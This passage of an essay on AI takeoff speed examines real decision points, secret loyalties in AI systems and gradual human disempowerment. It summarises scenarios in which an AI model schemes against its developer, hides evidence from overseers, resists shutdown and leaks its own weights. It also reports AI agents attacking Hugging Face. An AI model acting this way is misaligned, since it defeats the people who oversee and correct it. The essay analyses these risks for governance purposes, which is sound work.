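The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. People who run an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that others rely on. Or a few insiders could keep the strongest capabilities, such as hacking and strategic planning, for themselves. The paper is mainly about the seizure of a state, but its reasoning also applies to a company whose leaders want to train a model that their staff consider too dangerous.

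A secret project is more likely to be reported when more people work on it. If each person independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.6% with 100 people and about 60% with ten. The real chance that a team of ten stays silent is probably higher, because leaders can choose the people they trust most.

Threats to resign would also lose force before AI could replace everyone. In 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign, and their departure would have left at most about 70 people. The threat worked because the company would have been almost worthless without the staff who threatened to go. If AI had made each of the remaining 70 ten times as productive, they could in principle have done the work of 700, though they would have lacked much of their colleagues' knowledge. The tenfold gain is only Cotra's rough estimate for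 researchers at one company, but such threats weaken as each remaining person can do more.

AI systems could take over part of the role of the people they replace. A model that reliably refused to help with a secret project might be a better safeguard than an employee who is afraid of losing a job. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to set and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, audit systems for secret loyalties, and share access to the strongest systems with several parties. But company leaders control how models are trained, and researchers already work with versions that never refuse. Outsiders would therefore have to audit the versions used inside the company as well as those on sale.

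For now, staff have most of this power. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Employees who want conditions on automated research, such as a right to see what the agents are doing, have more leverage to demand them now than they will once the agents can do the work alone.

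### What to measure

The usual way to measure how much AI speeds up work is to let people use it on some tasks, forbid it on others, and compare the results, but this is getting harder. METR (2026) reported in February that its trial was probably missing the most active AI users, whom it most needed to study. The main reason seemed to be that developers now expect AI to help so much that they don't want to work without it. Lower pay probably also contributed, since the trial offered $50 an hour and the first one had offered $150. Benchmarks are also becoming less useful because the best models already solve most of the tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

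A better test of the feedback loop would track each month how much compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of ability, including with its internal models. If the decline in that amount keeps accelerating while the supply of chips for experiments grows at its old rate, AI labour is overcoming the shortage of compute. If the decline stops accelerating even as the developer runs many more agents, compute is holding research back, and outsiders have more time than the recent trend suggests. Anthropic has estimates of this kind but redacted them.

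Mandatory waits before developers use a new model for research could supply some of the missing evidence, because a developer could compare its rate of useful discoveries before and after it starts using the model. Two weeks is probably too short for a clear result, but 60 to 90 days might be enough, so Amodei's speed limit would be useful as an experiment even to people who doubt that AI research needs to be slowed.

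Measuring how much time outsiders have to act also requires recording when they learn about each model. METR's assessment used the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. If developers gave regulators that date for every model, and regulators recorded when they first heard of the model and when they could first have restricted it, anyone could compare those delays with the time the company took to build its next model.

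## Whether there are fewer real decision points than it seems

Learning about a model in time helps only if someone can still make a choice that matters. People who welcome a gradual takeoff expect many such choices, because each generation of models brings new decisions about training, internal use and release, and people make them with better evidence after watching the previous generation at work. Events in 2026 give this view some support. For example, METR had much better evidence about automated research at Anthropic in October than in May, because its staff had worked inside the company by then.

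Sceptics reply that many of these choices are not real decision points. A decision point is real only if someone could have chosen differently and the different choice would have changed the outcome. A company with no way to stop could not have chosen differently. If a company could stop but a rival would build the same model a few weeks later, stopping would change little.

### Ten chances or one

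Suppose a takeoff lasts two and a half years and a new generation of models arrives every three months. That gives people ten chances to prevent a disaster. If each has a 10% probability of success and they are all independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore about 65%.

If all ten fail for the same reason, the chance of success is only 10%, and the last nine chances add nothing.

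The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a shared obstacle, such as a race nobody can leave, defeats every attempt, and that without the obstacle each attempt has a 20% chance of success. Each attempt then has a 10% chance overall, and the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 45%. Ten more attempts would raise it only to 49%, while halving the chance of the obstacle would raise it to 67%. If the sceptics are right that such an obstacle exists, removing it would help much more than adding attempts.

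### Rivals and commitments

Competition is the most obvious shared obstacle. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who increasingly think they can't safely slow the race on their own and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain everyone.

If only one company stops, the resulting delay depends on its lead. If the leader stops permanently and its closest rival continues at the same speed, the next level of capability arrives later by the length of the lead. With a three-month lead, a six-week pause delays that level by six weeks, and a permanent stop delays it by three months. With a one-month lead, either would delay it by at most a month.

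So competition makes a lone stop less valuable, but not worthless. A month is about as long as the government's whole review period under Executive Order 14409. The calculation also assumes that rivals don't react. They might slow down too, or speed up by hiring the researchers and renting the chips that the leader no longer uses.

Contracts can settle a choice before anyone formally makes it. By the time Anthropic's board considers a future training run, the company will already have promised to buy many of the chips, and it will need new revenue to pay for them. On this view, the real decision was to sign the contracts, possibly years before the model existed.

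But a contract for computing power normally fixes how much a company buys and leaves it largely free to choose what to run. Anthropic could use the same chips to serve existing models to customers or to do safety research, as long as enough money came in. Such commitments therefore make a long halt much harder than a change of direction.

A company can also lose an option by neglecting it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop developing human skills because they expect AI to replace them. A developer that stops training junior researchers this year may be unable to return to human-led research in two years, even though nobody decided to give up that option.

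### Steps too small to notice

Suppose reviewers at an AI developer start by reading every change AI makes to the training code. They are busy, so each week they read 5% fewer changes than the week before. No single cut seems large enough to justify a meeting. After 20 weeks they read about 36% of the changes, and after a year about 7%.

The reviewers could have chosen differently in any of those weeks, but reversing one week's cut would have made almost no difference. The cuts mattered only as a series, which nobody had decided on as a whole.

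This problem is easier to fix than competition. If the company had required managers to meet when the share fell below 80%, they would have met in the fifth week. Such a rule would create a decision point, but it works only if someone measures the share honestly and the managers are willing to slow the work.

### Too late before anything looks wrong

A point of no return is the moment after which those who want a different outcome can no longer bring it about. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that this is the date to worry about, and that it could come years before AI controls anything. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gives three examples:

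- A developer has confined a superhuman AI, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger.
- Many weaker AI systems are making so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing them down or keeping them out of positions of power.
- AI persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that neither governments nor developers will take the risks seriously.

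The first two examples can happen without any AI attacking anyone or escaping. A government that waited for an attack or escape as a warning sign would act too late. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* adds that an AI takeover might happen before economic growth accelerates.

The difficulty with this argument is that people may not know when they have passed such a point. If they wrongly think they have, they may give up while they could still succeed. Kokotajlo also allows that influence may fade over several years and may already be fading. His second example doesn't yet describe the United States, where members of Congress have proposed bills that would create powers to block dangerous models, and some AI executives are asking for limits. It could still come true if the bills fail and the industry's revenue keeps growing.

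### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that humanity could lose control permanently without any AI or person seizing it. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need them. Workers receive around 60% of US GDP and consumer spending makes up around 70%, so businesses mostly have to employ people and sell them things they want. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve in the army.

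If AI did most of this work, people would lose much of that influence. A strike has little force if the employer can replace the strikers with software. Kulveit and colleagues compare states in such a future to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them.

Humans could lose control through many choices that each make sense to whoever makes them. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments may decide faster and better than a competitor that keeps strict human oversight. The competitor can refuse to follow, but it may lose business until it gives in or closes. Its managers have a real choice, but refusing does little to change the economy.

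A government could in principle change the outcome by imposing rules on every firm, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that fixing one system can weaken another. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay an income to people who have lost their jobs. Those people could still buy what they need, but they would depend on the government for money, and the government would no longer depend on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues offer some proposals but conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

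*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind and notes that they assume, openly or not, that AI progress continues without interruption. The dispute here is over whether anyone can interrupt it. The argument is also less relevant to a very short takeoff, because tax systems and armies usually change over years. If superintelligence arrives within months, decisions at a few developers will probably matter more.

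Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. A government could set levels of these measures at which it must act, much like the 80% rule for reviewers. Voters would be wise to ask for this while the government still depends on them.

### The vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and others, follows one decision in much more detail. In the story, the leading American developer, OpenBrain, finds signs in September 2027 that its best model, Agent-4, is working against it. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The safety team wants to stop using the model. After an employee leaks the team's memo to the press, the White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders.

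The story has two endings, and two committee members' votes decide between them. AI kills almost everyone in 2030 if the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, while people keep control if it votes 6–4 to slow down.

After voting to slow down, the committee first locks the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies communicate, rather than shutting the model off immediately. Researchers then question isolated copies, which tell contradictory lies, and this gives the company's leaders enough evidence to shut the model down. This is the gradualist argument in its strongest form, because a limited, reversible step produced the evidence for a bigger one.

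If the committee votes to continue, it becomes much less likely to stop later. Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, which works out what evidence would make the committee stop and makes sure none appears. The calculation with ten chances didn't account for how one failure can lower the odds of every later attempt. Early decision points may therefore matter far more than late ones.

In the story, slowing down also loses OpenBrain its lead, because Agent-4 could speed up AI research by a factor of 70 and its safer replacement manages only a factor of 20. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to close the projects of five American competitors and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. Without that intervention, the vote would probably not have been enough.

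AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (January 2026) explores what would happen if two assumptions in the group's earlier scenario were wrong. In this version, OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. The president orders OpenBrain to terminate every running copy. This choice saved people in the earlier scenario, but here it comes too late, because Agent-4 has already deliberately let Chinese hackers steal its weights. It later leaks them around the world.

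Events have moved somewhat more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90% and reported that one political prediction had failed, because China did not seem to have merged its AI projects by mid-2026. According to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting group, several of the scenario's authors moved their forecasts to later dates during 2025, and two of them moved back towards earlier dates in early 2026.

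The group now explicitly assumes in its forecasts that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. The forecasts can therefore help estimate how soon a committee might face such a vote, but not how it would vote.

In July 2026, AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan for avoiding both endings of *AI 2027*. In it, American and Chinese leaders delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists four principles behind the plan, one of which is to keep progress reversible. If the deal collapsed, the two sides would destroy computing capacity built since it began, for example with kill switches that each side's rival controls. This would push back the point of no return if the switches worked and leaders were prepared to use them. Kokotajlo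 conceded in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the intended audience is "probably not going to listen".

### Forty-three games

In a game, players make the choices that a scenario's writers would otherwise make. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games of "Intelligence Rising" played between September 2020 and July 2024.

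Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. Each turn, every team chose up to two policy actions and divided its effort among AI research projects, without knowing what the others would do. Teams could keep some moves secret. A facilitator decided what happened next. The most advanced technology in the game was AI that would transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

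The results mostly support the sceptics. In most games, companies advanced faster than governments could respond, and new policies were usually reactions to the last problem. Companies talked to governments about safety but often gave it low priority internally. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn, so stopping one of them would not have been enough. Cutting off chip supplies slowed progress but did not stop it.

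Later chances were not always better. Negotiations near the end usually failed to produce a deal that satisfied both states, and players often broke the hasty agreements they did make. Governments that acted firmly on safety early sometimes lost interest a few turns later. Players had the best prospects when they recognised the problem early, built trust over years and agreed on strict verification. Even then, facilitators typically rolled dice to decide whether the final AI was safe.

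These findings deserve less weight than results from 43 games otherwise might. The slow governments are partly a result of the rules, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments take the initiative. Three facilitators helped create the game, ran it, judged the players' moves and wrote about it. They filled in the standard record form for only 17 of the games. Most groups included people who worked on AI or were training to, and their choices when playing a president for an afternoon are weak evidence of how a president would act.

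Neither a story nor a game can show how likely a real committee is to vote for a slowdown. *AI 2027* invents its 6–4 votes and could have made them 9–1. But these exercises can help planners find gaps in a plan. For example, anyone who proposes to shut down a dangerous model should now be able to explain what happens if someone has already stolen a copy.

### From the July attack to the November delay

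The months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are the best real-world case for the test. OpenAI slowed one model in August and had paused training its most capable models by mid-November. On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its next generation by at least six weeks. Both companies had a real alternative, because both could have carried on, and Anthropic, at least, had planned to.

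Both companies also had reasons other than the attack, so they might have slowed down without it.

The delays changed the two companies' schedules but may not have changed much else. Because both leaders slowed down, what matters is their lead over the nearest company that did not. Anthropic's six-week delay could slow the whole field by six weeks if that company is two months behind, but by only about two weeks if it is two weeks behind. Either delay would be useful, but short compared with the four months or more between the attack and Anthropic's announcement. At about twice its old pace, Anthropic made roughly eight months of progress in that time.

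The September call for pacing was meant to solve this problem by slowing everyone down together. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously. Companies that normally compete were asking for restraint, which gave the government an unusual opportunity. Yet the White House Accord, signed at the end of the month, let the companies decide whether to stop a model. No company is publicly known to have stopped or changed a model because of the accord, so it has so far failed the second half of the test.

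Congress had the same opportunity and had passed no frontier AI law by 5 December, but the strongest bills were only days old, so it may not have missed its chance. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* notes that the EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass. It also suggests that meaningful international cooperation may become possible only after incidents serious enough to force leaders to act together. The July attack was not serious enough to make the United States and China agree on a shared limit.

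The events also complicate the calculation with ten chances, because shared causes can help as well as hurt. One visible attack gave developers, a state attorney general and members of Congress a reason to act within a few months, whereas ten separate minor warnings might not have led any of them to act. A gradual takeoff may have a few periods when many people can act at once, separated by long stretches when hardly anyone can. If so, it matters a great deal whether laws and plans are ready before the next of these periods begins.

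Anthropic must next decide in January whether to start the postponed training or extend the delay. By then, about six months will have passed since the July attack, and some rivals may have kept training throughout.
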